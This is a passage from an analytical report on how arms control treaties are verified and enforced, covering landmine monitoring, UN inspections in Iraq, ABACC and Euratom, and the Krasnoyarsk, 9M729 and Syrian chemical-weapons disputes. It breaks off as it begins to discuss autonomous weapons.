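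Researchers for Landmine Monitor and its sister publication on cluster munitions do most of the checking. They compare governments' reports with news coverage, hospital records, photographs and the findings of mine-clearance teams, and publish the results country by country. They have no right to enter military depots, but they can often establish whether somebody has used a mine, because mines injure people, stay in the ground and frequently carry markings that show the type and maker.

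Campaigners have sometimes obtained results that governments did not seek. Yemeni troops laid mines near Sanaa in 2011. Journalists and Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, reported the casualties, and in 2013 Yemen's government admitted that it had broken the convention. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines around the town of Izium while Russia occupied it. Ukraine had wide sympathy at the time, so the report is some evidence that campaign groups can judge fairly.

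Members of the mine-ban treaty have reported destroying more than 55 million stockpiled landmines, and by the end of 2023 every member of the cluster-munition convention that had declared a stockpile had reported destroying it. This is encouraging but hard to attribute to the monitoring, because most states that joined had already decided to give up the weapons. Hospital records also would not reveal a hidden depot. Publicity has not always been enough to make members meet their deadlines. Belarus, Greece and Turkey all missed their March 2008 deadline for destroying their stockpiled landmines, and Belarus took another nine years to finish.

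The worst setback came from members withdrawing openly, not from undetected cheating. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention, and Lithuania also left the cluster-munition convention. They cited the threat from Russia, which was using both weapons in Ukraine. Russia had joined neither treaty, so even perfect verification of the members would not have kept these five states in.

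### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework for separate protocols, each of which restricts a type of weapon. Two of the protocols require annual reports, but none has an inspectorate. At the CCW's conference in November 2026, members agreed to work on an instrument on autonomous weapons, but procedural disputes prevented even a general discussion of how well states were carrying out the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

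The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were then close to being deployed. A Chinese company had offered one for sale at an arms fair that year, and just as the negotiations were ending, the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. Since then there have been scattered reports of soldiers and pilots with laser injuries, but no army is known to have blinded enemy troops in large numbers.

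With no inspectors to fear, armies most likely obey the ban because they give up very little. They have other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and the protocol lets them keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. It does not forbid them to build or store blinding lasers. An army that used them could also expect its enemy to do the same, and its own pilots and gunners would be especially exposed. The timing helped too, since no armed force had yet built its plans around the weapon.

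A state would gain so little from using the weapon that even a small chance of exposure should deter it. The chance is probably high, because an eye doctor can recognise a laser burn on the retina, and a unit that suffered many of them would know what had happened. Secret stockpiles would be much harder to find, but they would be of little use to a state that could not fire the weapons without being exposed.

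## Parties or a supervisory body: what decides the choice and what the record shows

Armies have mostly obeyed the ban on blinding lasers without inspectors, but a state can gain far more from hidden missiles, plutonium or nerve agents, and other states may notice nothing until it tests or uses them. Agreements on these therefore need inspectors, either the other states' own officers or an international organisation's staff.

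### Who would notice a violation

In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) tries to explain why treaties on money, trade, human rights and nuclear weapons have such different monitors. In Dai's theory, the choice of monitor depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a violation, and on whether those victims can easily tell that it happened and who is responsible.

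| | Victims can easily detect a violation | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Their governments want to protect them** | Victims alert their governments, which complain: trade | An organisation monitors: International Monetary Fund loans, the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Their governments do not** | Victims and campaign groups monitor: human rights | Campaign groups monitor: many environmental treaties |

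The World Trade Organization can rely on companies to detect most violations, because an exporter notices at once when a foreign government blocks its goods, and its own government has reason to take up the complaint. A torture victim also knows who is responsible, but it is usually the victim's own government, so campaign groups have to collect the evidence and publish it.

A secret weapons programme threatens other states, which want to protect themselves but may see no sign of the danger. Dai concludes that these states must either monitor one another or pay an organisation to do it, and that the organisation is more efficient when there are many members. Two states need only two sets of inspectors, but if 190 states each visited every other state once a year, they would make 35,910 visits, about twelve times the number of verifications the IAEA carried out in 2025.

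Dai's theory fits the landmine convention fairly well, since the victims often live in the country whose army laid the mines, and campaign groups do most of the checking. It does not fit the Biological Weapons Convention. The victims of a violation would be other states with little chance of detecting it, so under Dai's theory the Convention should have a strong organisation, but it has only a small support unit. The theory also leaves out the harm that inspection can do to the inspected state, which was one of the American objections to a verification protocol in 2001.

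Krass argued in a 1985 book for SIPRI that governments accepted the IAEA because the United States controlled nuclear technology that they wanted, and they had to accept inspection to get it. Krass doubted that they would have created the Agency in 1957 just to stop the spread of weapons. No single supplier controlled chemical technology in the same way, yet governments agreed in 1993 to set up the OPCW. A bargain of this kind therefore helps, but governments can create a supervisory body without one.

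Many treaties provide for monitoring by both the parties and a supervisory body. In *Information & International Agreements* (2010), Koremenos and Raustiala examined a random sample of 235 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Nine were disarmament agreements, and eight of those provided for monitoring. Of these eight, six involved member states in the monitoring and five involved an existing international organisation, so at least three used both. Nine treaties are too few to support a general rule.

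### The same questions for both

| Question | Inspection by the parties | Supervisory body |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often a close look at a few weapons | Often wider access to sites, with less detail on each weapon |
| Expertise | Officers who handle similar weapons at home | Specialists from many countries, some on short contracts |
| Cost | Each state pays for its own inspectors and satellites | Members share one inspectorate, which suffers if they pay late |
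| Impartiality | Nobody expects any | Staff work for all members, but many tips come from governments |
| Secrets | The host's rival sees whatever its inspectors see | The host must trust the staff not to pass secrets on |
| Equality | Equal rights, but poor states may be unable to use them | All members benefit, but some may escape inspection |
| Conclusion | Each government draws its own | The body reports, and governments usually decide what to do |
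| If relations sour | Either of two rivals can stop the inspections | One state can shut the inspectors out, while work elsewhere continues |

The evidence on access comes from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026 about 60 people, from arms control professionals to graduate students, spent two days analysing it. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification mechanisms, the separate checks that treaties provide for. The parties carry out 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, but 20 of the 38 in treaties with more members. Organisations tend to have access to whole areas, while the parties more often examine individual items.

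Chennery and colleagues also found that organisations are responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. They take this as a sign that credibility matters when one state accuses another. But these mechanisms are rights written into treaties, and no state has ever used the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the two-party mechanisms also come from a few American–Soviet treaties, so the 99 mechanisms are not all independent choices.

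Organisations seem better than the parties at permanent surveillance. Using the same database, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that organisations use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of the parties. An organisation can maintain cameras and seals in many countries for decades, but keeping its experts can be harder. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a steady loss of expertise.

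Small states have the most to gain from a supervisory body. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that might have been a South African nuclear test. According to SIPRI, a panel convened by the president's science adviser thought it probably was not a nuclear explosion, while the US Naval Research Laboratory thought it was. The United States kept the data secret, so Angola and Mozambique, which had more reason to worry, could not assess the flash themselves. France had proposed an international satellite agency in 1978. A UN study later put its cost at less than 1 per cent of annual world spending on arms, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the agency.

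But a supervisory body does not guarantee equality. *Who Watches the Watchers*, an essay based on Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi's analysis of 128 agreements, reports that powers to monitor and duties to comply tend to grow together, while the power to contest a finding lags behind. Treaties with many members offer more consultation and weaker inspection than two-party treaties. The essay's main example of inequality is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons.

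Powerful states have also resisted letting an outside body draw conclusions about them or for them. In the 1920s the US secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, refused to accept foreign supervision of naval limits. During the test-ban talks, members of Congress objected to an international commission that would judge whether the evidence justified an inspection. One senator insisted that "no other nationality, no other group of people can overrule" American scientists. Yet such a commission can also protect the inspected state by discouraging requests that have little evidence behind them. Between two rivals, refusing to admit inspectors looks like guilt, even if the host only wants to protect an unrelated secret.

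### Scoring the treaties

In *Trust but Quantify*, another paper from the two-day event, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence, how automatically inspections start, provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

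| Agreement | Who checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | The parties | 58.69 |
| New START | The parties | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | The parties | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | The IAEA | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | The parties | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | The parties | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | The parties | 13.82 |

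Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

The ranking is weak evidence that the parties can inspect harder. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, though their online tool lets readers try other weights. It also seems odd that the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers enter any station at any time, scores lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A score based on treaty provisions also cannot show whether anyone carries them out. New START, for example, comes second although its last inspection took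 place in 2020. The top three are all agreements between the same two countries, so the ranking may reflect American–Russian rivalry more than inspection by the parties in general.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had none, not even a duty to report or consult. Seventeen agreements from the 1990s had what they call independent verification, compared with none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s.

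These figures cannot show whether a supervisory body works better. The team describes its top category as checking by an independent body such as the IAEA, but its examples include SALT, the INF Treaty and START, under which the parties checked each other, in SALT's case without inspectors. The decline since the 1990s therefore covers new verified agreements of both kinds.

The 40 per cent also depends on which agreements one counts. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 89 per cent of disarmament agreements in a random sample called for monitoring. In the 2010 draft, that percentage was eight treaties out of nine. The Uppsala list is much longer and starts a century before the Treaty of Versailles, so it includes many agreements from before modern inspection existed.

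### How neutral were the UN inspectors in Iraq?

The UN commissions in Iraq had powers that no voluntary treaty has given its inspectors. The Security Council created the first, UNSCOM, in April 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

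UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. More than 40 countries helped it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). As Iraq became better at hiding things, UNSCOM also began to collect intelligence. An operation called Shake the Tree used commercial scanners to listen to the radios of Iraqis moving evidence away from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, told the Boston Globe that the United States had since taken it over and no longer shared the results. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, called this completely false.

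Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the United States also ran an operation that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They built in hidden antennas that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Most of these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

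Gellman's account rests on documents and unnamed American officials. Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the system was installed, found the account hard to believe because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all declined to repeat earlier categorical denials, which makes the account more credible. One American official said the United States "did not want to rely on a multinational body" for access to Iraqi military messages.

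The spying scandal weakened the claim that a supervisory body is neutral, mainly by casting doubt on whether it protects the host's secrets. It does not show that UNSCOM invented or ignored evidence about weapons. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, UNSCOM accused Iraq of concealment, and both were apparently right. In one respect the arrangement was worse for Iraq than an openly American inspection, because Iraq could have prepared for a visit by its enemy but had accepted the relays as UN equipment.

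UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A UN panel then recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council followed this advice when it created UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, in December 1999.

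When UNMOVIC reached Iraq in November 2002, the country had gone nearly four years without UN weapons inspections. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites before the invasion of March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes. American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. UNMOVIC needed intelligence from governments, but its judgement proved more reliable than that of the government that had supplied much of it.

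### Do the parties inspect harder, and for how long?

Under New START, the United States and Russia counted the warheads on each other's missiles. No supervisory body has done this. That supports the view that rivals inspect more thoroughly, at least where they have equal access, though the two countries have never let a supervisory body try. In 1996 they and the IAEA began working on a way for the Agency to check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. The project ended in 2002, and neither country put the system into use.

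Inspection by the parties has also been easily interrupted. Russia's war in Ukraine kept New START inspections from resuming after the pandemic. An earlier interruption happened without a dispute, when START I expired in December 2009 before its replacement was ready, and inspections did not resume until 2011. According to a news report quoted by Koremenos, this was the first time in 15 years that American officials could not inspect Russia's long-range nuclear bases.

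Chemical weapons offer the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same two countries planned to inspect each other and ended up with inspectors from a supervisory body. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical stockpiles under mutual inspection, but the agreement never came into force. The OPCW's inspectors monitored the destruction instead. They continued in Russia until 2017, three years after it annexed Crimea, and in the United States until July 2023, five months after Russia suspended New START.

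The OPCW's presence is probably only part of the reason. Both governments wanted to get rid of old and dangerous stocks, and neither still relied on them. Even so, neither could end the inspections in the other country by recalling its own officers.

Supervisory bodies lose access as well. Iraq shut out UNSCOM, North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors, and Iran has kept them away from its enriched uranium since June 2025. The IAEA still inspects other countries, which is an advantage over a two-party treaty, but that does little to reassure a government worried mainly about Iran.

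### Inspectors from both sides under one roof

Argentina and Brazil combined the two approaches. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After their military governments fell, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in Rio de Janeiro.

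ABACC has a small permanent staff and calls on inspectors who normally work for the Brazilian and Argentine governments. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They know the technology and have a national interest in finding anything wrong, but they work under common rules and report to ABACC. The two countries have equal numbers of members on its governing commission, so neither can control it alone.

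Two friendly neighbours might still agree to overlook each other's violations. Under an agreement signed later in 1991, the IAEA therefore inspects both countries too. The IAEA and ABACC share equipment and often visit together, but each must reach its own conclusion. This reassures other countries but duplicates some work. Secrecy can still obstruct inspection. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels and would not let the IAEA see them. The two sides had to negotiate a compromise that gave inspectors a better view.

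Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, has a stronger central authority. SIPRI traces Euratom's origin partly to a wish to obtain American nuclear technology and assure the United States that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and check civilian nuclear material even in France, which has nuclear weapons. The Commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months over failures in the factory's nuclear accounting.

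During the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that inspection by Euratom would amount to West European allies inspecting themselves. The compromise, signed in 1973, kept Euratom's inspectors but gave the IAEA the right to verify their findings and make its own measurements. Since the 1990s the two have divided up some of the work to avoid doing everything twice, but the IAEA must make sure that it does not simply accept Euratom's results.

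Euratom depends on European laws and institutions that few rivals share, so ABACC looks easier to copy. The two Koreas tried something similar in January 1992, when they agreed to ban nuclear weapons from the peninsula and inspect each other through a joint commission. Argentina and Brazil had started opening their plants to each other before they created ABACC, but the Koreas had not. Their commission met repeatedly, failed to agree on which sites to inspect, and never carried out an inspection.

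## From suspicion to a finding and a response

When inspectors find a violation, governments have to respond. In January 1961, while diplomats argued over how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Iklé asked in the journal *Foreign Affairs* what they would do after detecting one. Iklé was an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Roberts (2001) points out in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that opponents of arms control tend to treat the question as rhetorical, but that Iklé tried to answer it.

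### What a cheat has to fear

A state considering cheating weighs whether it would gain from it. Iklé argued in 1961 that even a high chance of detection will not deter such a state if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". His 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divides the possible reactions into four: world opinion, the injured state's political response, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go further.

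Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. Political and economic sanctions might restrain a cautious government but would have less effect on an adventurous one. The injured state might also drop the sanctions to protect other policies it cared about more.

The injured state can restore the military balance by building the weapons it would have built without the treaty. Iklé described the cheat's view of this response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before the treaty if somebody does, so l in the deterrence inequality given earlier is close to zero. Arming beyond the old balance would threaten the cheat with a real loss, but the injured state would have to pay for the weapons and risk a faster arms race, so the cheat may doubt that it will do this.

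Restoring the balance does hurt a violator that wanted the treaty to survive. If the treaty was saving it money or holding back a weapon it feared, losing the treaty is itself a penalty. How much a violator has to lose therefore depends partly on how much it still values the treaty, which can change over time.

### When the parties judge each other

In a treaty between two rivals, a complaint usually starts as a private question in their joint commission. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining government can publicly accuse the other, suspend some of its own obligations, or withdraw. The United States suspended some of its obligations in 2023, when it withheld data under New START.

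Private talks can settle even a serious problem if both governments want them to. The first START treaty barred the two sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty required a new type to look different, and the RS-24 did not. Podvig and Woolf think this could have counted as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have kept. The United States chose not to pursue the issue. The commission agreed that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the launchers and attach a red box to the front of each missile's container, so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

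The red box kept the treaty working but redefined the problem to do so. A government that cared more about the warhead limit than about good relations with Russia could reasonably have objected.

Public accusation puts more pressure on the accused state, but it can reveal intelligence sources and make it embarrassing to back down. It may also encourage other violations. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation, found that US leaders hid violations when they thought a country's progress was irreversible and that the news would lead others to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise a punishment. The lack of a public accusation is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found a violation.

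Withdrawal is the last step. It frees the injured state to build the banned weapon, but the violator can then also do openly what it had been doing in secret.

### When a supervisory body reports

When a supervisory body's inspectors report a problem, its board of member states can vote to demand that the inspected state correct it and, if the state refuses, turn to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's board did over Iran in September 2026.

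The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, which no inspectorate can do. But its permanent members can veto action against themselves or their allies. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks. That November Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that had been naming those responsible.

Besides a veto, another obstacle is that most members of a large treaty are not threatened by any particular violation, as Roberts points out. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. In a treaty between two rivals, a violation by one clearly concerns the other.

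Members may also distrust the accuser. In the "yellow rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this damaged the credibility of later American charges. He also thinks some governments find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. An international inspectorate's report makes that excuse harder to use, though it does not remove the other reasons for doing nothing.

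### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States complained in the joint commission about a large radar that the Soviet Union was building far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences. It also required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar placed elsewhere might track missiles over the country's own territory and guide interceptors towards them.

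The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in that charge, but the Soviet Union never managed to get the American complaint dropped in exchange for dropping its own.

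The case was unusually easy to argue because neither side disputed where the radar was or which way it faced. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and confirmed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, and Soviet delegates also had to concede this point in the commission. But the visitors largely agreed that it would be a poor radar for missile defence. By Nitze's standard, the violation did not call for a military response.

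The Reagan administration pursued the accusation anyway, because a government that ignored one treaty might ignore others. The accusation was also useful at home. The administration had just announced a plan for a nationwide missile defence, which the ABM Treaty did not allow, and it could answer critics by pointing to Soviet cheating.

The Soviet Union offered to stop construction or change the radar's purpose. The United States insisted on demolition and indicated that the Senate was unlikely to approve the START treaty while the dispute lasted. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and in September 1989 he agreed, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush, to dismantle the radar. The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

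This was the only success among the four cases in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for an American defence think tank. The others were Germany after 1919, Iraq and North Korea. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet Union, because it expected an American reaction it could tolerate. That is almost a pure example of Iklé's argument. Nobody could hide a building of that size from satellites, so better monitoring would have made no difference to the decision to build it.

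### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. American officials privately raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, long after the treaty's inspections had ended. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

The charge depended on two sets of tests. The United States said Russia first fired the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land, then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a road-mobile launcher. The treaty allowed the first kind of test if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. Either test could have been legal by itself, but if both used the same missile, deploying it on the mobile launcher broke the treaty.

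Russia denied ever testing a ground-launched missile to a banned range. It apparently maintained that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was a different one. The United States seems to have had convincing evidence that the two were identical, according to Podvig and Woolf, and some NATO allies who saw it agreed. But the United States did not show it to Russia or the public. The treaty's commission did not meet on the subject until late 2016. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017, and described the alleged violation publicly a year after that.

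Russia had complaints of its own:

- The United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets when it tested its missile defences.
- American armed drones were, in Russia's view, a kind of banned cruise missile.
- American interceptors on land in Europe used the Mk-41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships and might do the same on land.

The United States rejected all three. The first two were more than a decade old when the 9M729 dispute began, so Russia had not invented them in response.

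The Obama administration was willing to discuss how Russia could return to compliance, even if the violation had been inadvertent, but Russia first had to admit the violation, and it would not. In December 2018 the Trump administration declared a material breach, and on 2 February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August.

Later events gave some support to both sides' charges. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a Mk-41 launcher to fire a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres, although the Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Europe. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, once over a distance of more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the United States' central accusation, about the missile's range, was correct.

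Podvig and Woolf criticise the United States for making its case piecemeal, and compare this unfavourably with the Krasnoyarsk dispute, where both sides knew the facts. More openness might have helped, but it is hard to believe that it would have been enough. Russia had expressed reservations about the INF Treaty for years and had no prospect of a new agreement that it badly wanted. Losing the treaty hurt Russia much less than losing START would have hurt Gorbachev.

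### Chemical attacks in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and declared 26 sites, but chemical attacks continued. After a veto in the Security Council blocked renewal of the joint UN–OPCW team's mandate, the Convention's members bypassed the Council. In June 2018 they voted to create an Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW, where no country has a veto. The new team was to identify who had carried out an attack, while the existing fact-finding mission established only whether one had happened.

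The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine on the town's hospital in the third. Syria and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria also refused to cooperate with the team.

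Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin by 2014, so the finding that it had used sarin in 2017 implied that the government had kept some back or made more. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites connected with the attacks and any remaining weapons, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria did none of these things by the deadline.

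In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. The OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Losing the other rights mattered very little to a government fighting for survival in a civil war, and the suspension had no effect on whether Syria met the three demands.

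Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. From March 2025 they visited more than 20 of over 100 suspected sites that Assad's government had never declared, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The next month Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration. In August, 42 aerial bombs were destroyed and their destruction was verified, although Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that they were empty. By October, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, 18 suspects were in custody in Syria.

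The original terms of the suspension required Syria to complete all three measures before it regained its rights. In November 2025 the members changed those terms to let the Council restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made". Their decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Syria would not yet have qualified under the original terms, since 19 of the 26 questions about its declaration remained open in June 2026.

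Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, defends the decision in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, arguing that it does not affect Syria's obligations or the criminal responsibility of individuals. The drawback is that the next state to lose its vote will know that members may settle for less than they first demanded. But keeping the penalty would have punished the new government, which was opening its sites, for the previous government's concealment of them.

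Some questions remain unanswered despite Syria's cooperation. In January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that the Syrian authorities had reported, but the cylinders had disappeared. The army opened an investigation. At a conference in November, Syria asked for a timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

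### Help or punishment?

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about what usually causes violations, and therefore about how to respond. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states generally mean to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate agreements that suit them, feel some obligation to honour them, and save effort by following a settled rule. When a state falls short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or it needs more time. Sanctions do little about any of these problems, and they burden the states that impose them. Chayes and Chayes prefer to manage compliance through openness, consultation, technical help and persistent pressure on states to explain their conduct.

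George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is high but think this is mainly because most treaties require little. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it. Deeper treaties offer greater benefits, but also a greater temptation to cheat while others comply, so they need heavier penalties. By the deterrence inequality, if a deeper treaty makes cheating ten times as tempting and detection no more likely, the penalty must be ten times as heavy.

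Podvig and Woolf observe that the early American–Soviet agreements often formalised choices that the two sides would probably have made anyway. Before the ABM Treaty, the US Senate had nearly voted to stop paying for missile defences, and the Soviet Union had cut back its own programme. Good compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both required large reductions and the two sides made them without any formal system of penalties. One possible explanation is that relations had already improved, so the two governments wanted the reductions and had less reason to cheat. Another is that each side could have rearmed if the other had cheated, which is a penalty even if it isn't written into a treaty.

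Management works well for many routine compliance problems, such as the late first declarations of many OPCW members. The RS-24 dispute also ended in a negotiated adjustment, although it concerned a deliberate Russian decision rather than a misunderstanding.

The Krasnoyarsk case gives more support to enforcement. The Soviet Union chose the site because it was convenient, and its argument about the word "periphery" looks like an excuse. The commission and the congressional visit clarified the facts, but the Soviet Union admitted the violation only after six years of discussion, when a treaty that Gorbachev wanted was at risk. The pressure worked without military retaliation or economic sanctions.

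The 9M729 dispute supports part of each view. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range vaguely, its inspections had lapsed and the consultations went badly, problems Chayes and Chayes would recognise. But if Russia knowingly deployed a banned missile, a clearer text would not have stopped it. By withdrawing, the United States regained the freedom to build such missiles, but this did not make Russia give up its own and so did not supply the missing penalty.

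Under Assad, Syria understood its obligations and had the means to meet them, but its government hid weapons and used them. Losing a vote was far too light a punishment to change that. Since the government changed in December 2024, Syria's obligations have stayed the same, but the appropriate response has changed almost completely, because the main problems are now the ones that management is meant to solve. Inspectors face landmines, damaged sites and missing records, and the OPCW estimates that it needs about €12.3 million extra for the work in 2027.

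Koch and colleagues take the enforcement view further. They found that the threat of military action may have been the most effective inducement in three of their four cases. They acknowledge that choosing only cases in which a state had cheated may skew the results. They also admit that the invasion of Iraq settled the question of compliance but caused enormous losses. Their claim that agreements between two parties are easier to enforce rests on Krasnoyarsk alone, and the INF Treaty, another agreement between the same two powers, collapsed a year after they published the claim.

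Even Chayes, writing alone after the September 2001 attacks, accepted that arms control has to deter potential violators as well as reassure states that comply. A government that has just noticed something suspicious often cannot tell which kind of state it is dealing with. Asking for an explanation takes little effort and may reveal a mistake, but a state that is cheating can use the talks to gain time. The OPCW's 90-day limit for Syria restricted the delay but did not give Assad a strong reason to comply before the time ran out.

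## What could be limited in military AI, and what an inspector could see

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely operated weapon may look identical, but a human operator commands each attack. For more than ten years, the members of the CCW, the framework treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. They have spent most of that time on what the rules should say and very little on how anyone would check compliance.

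### Where the talks stand

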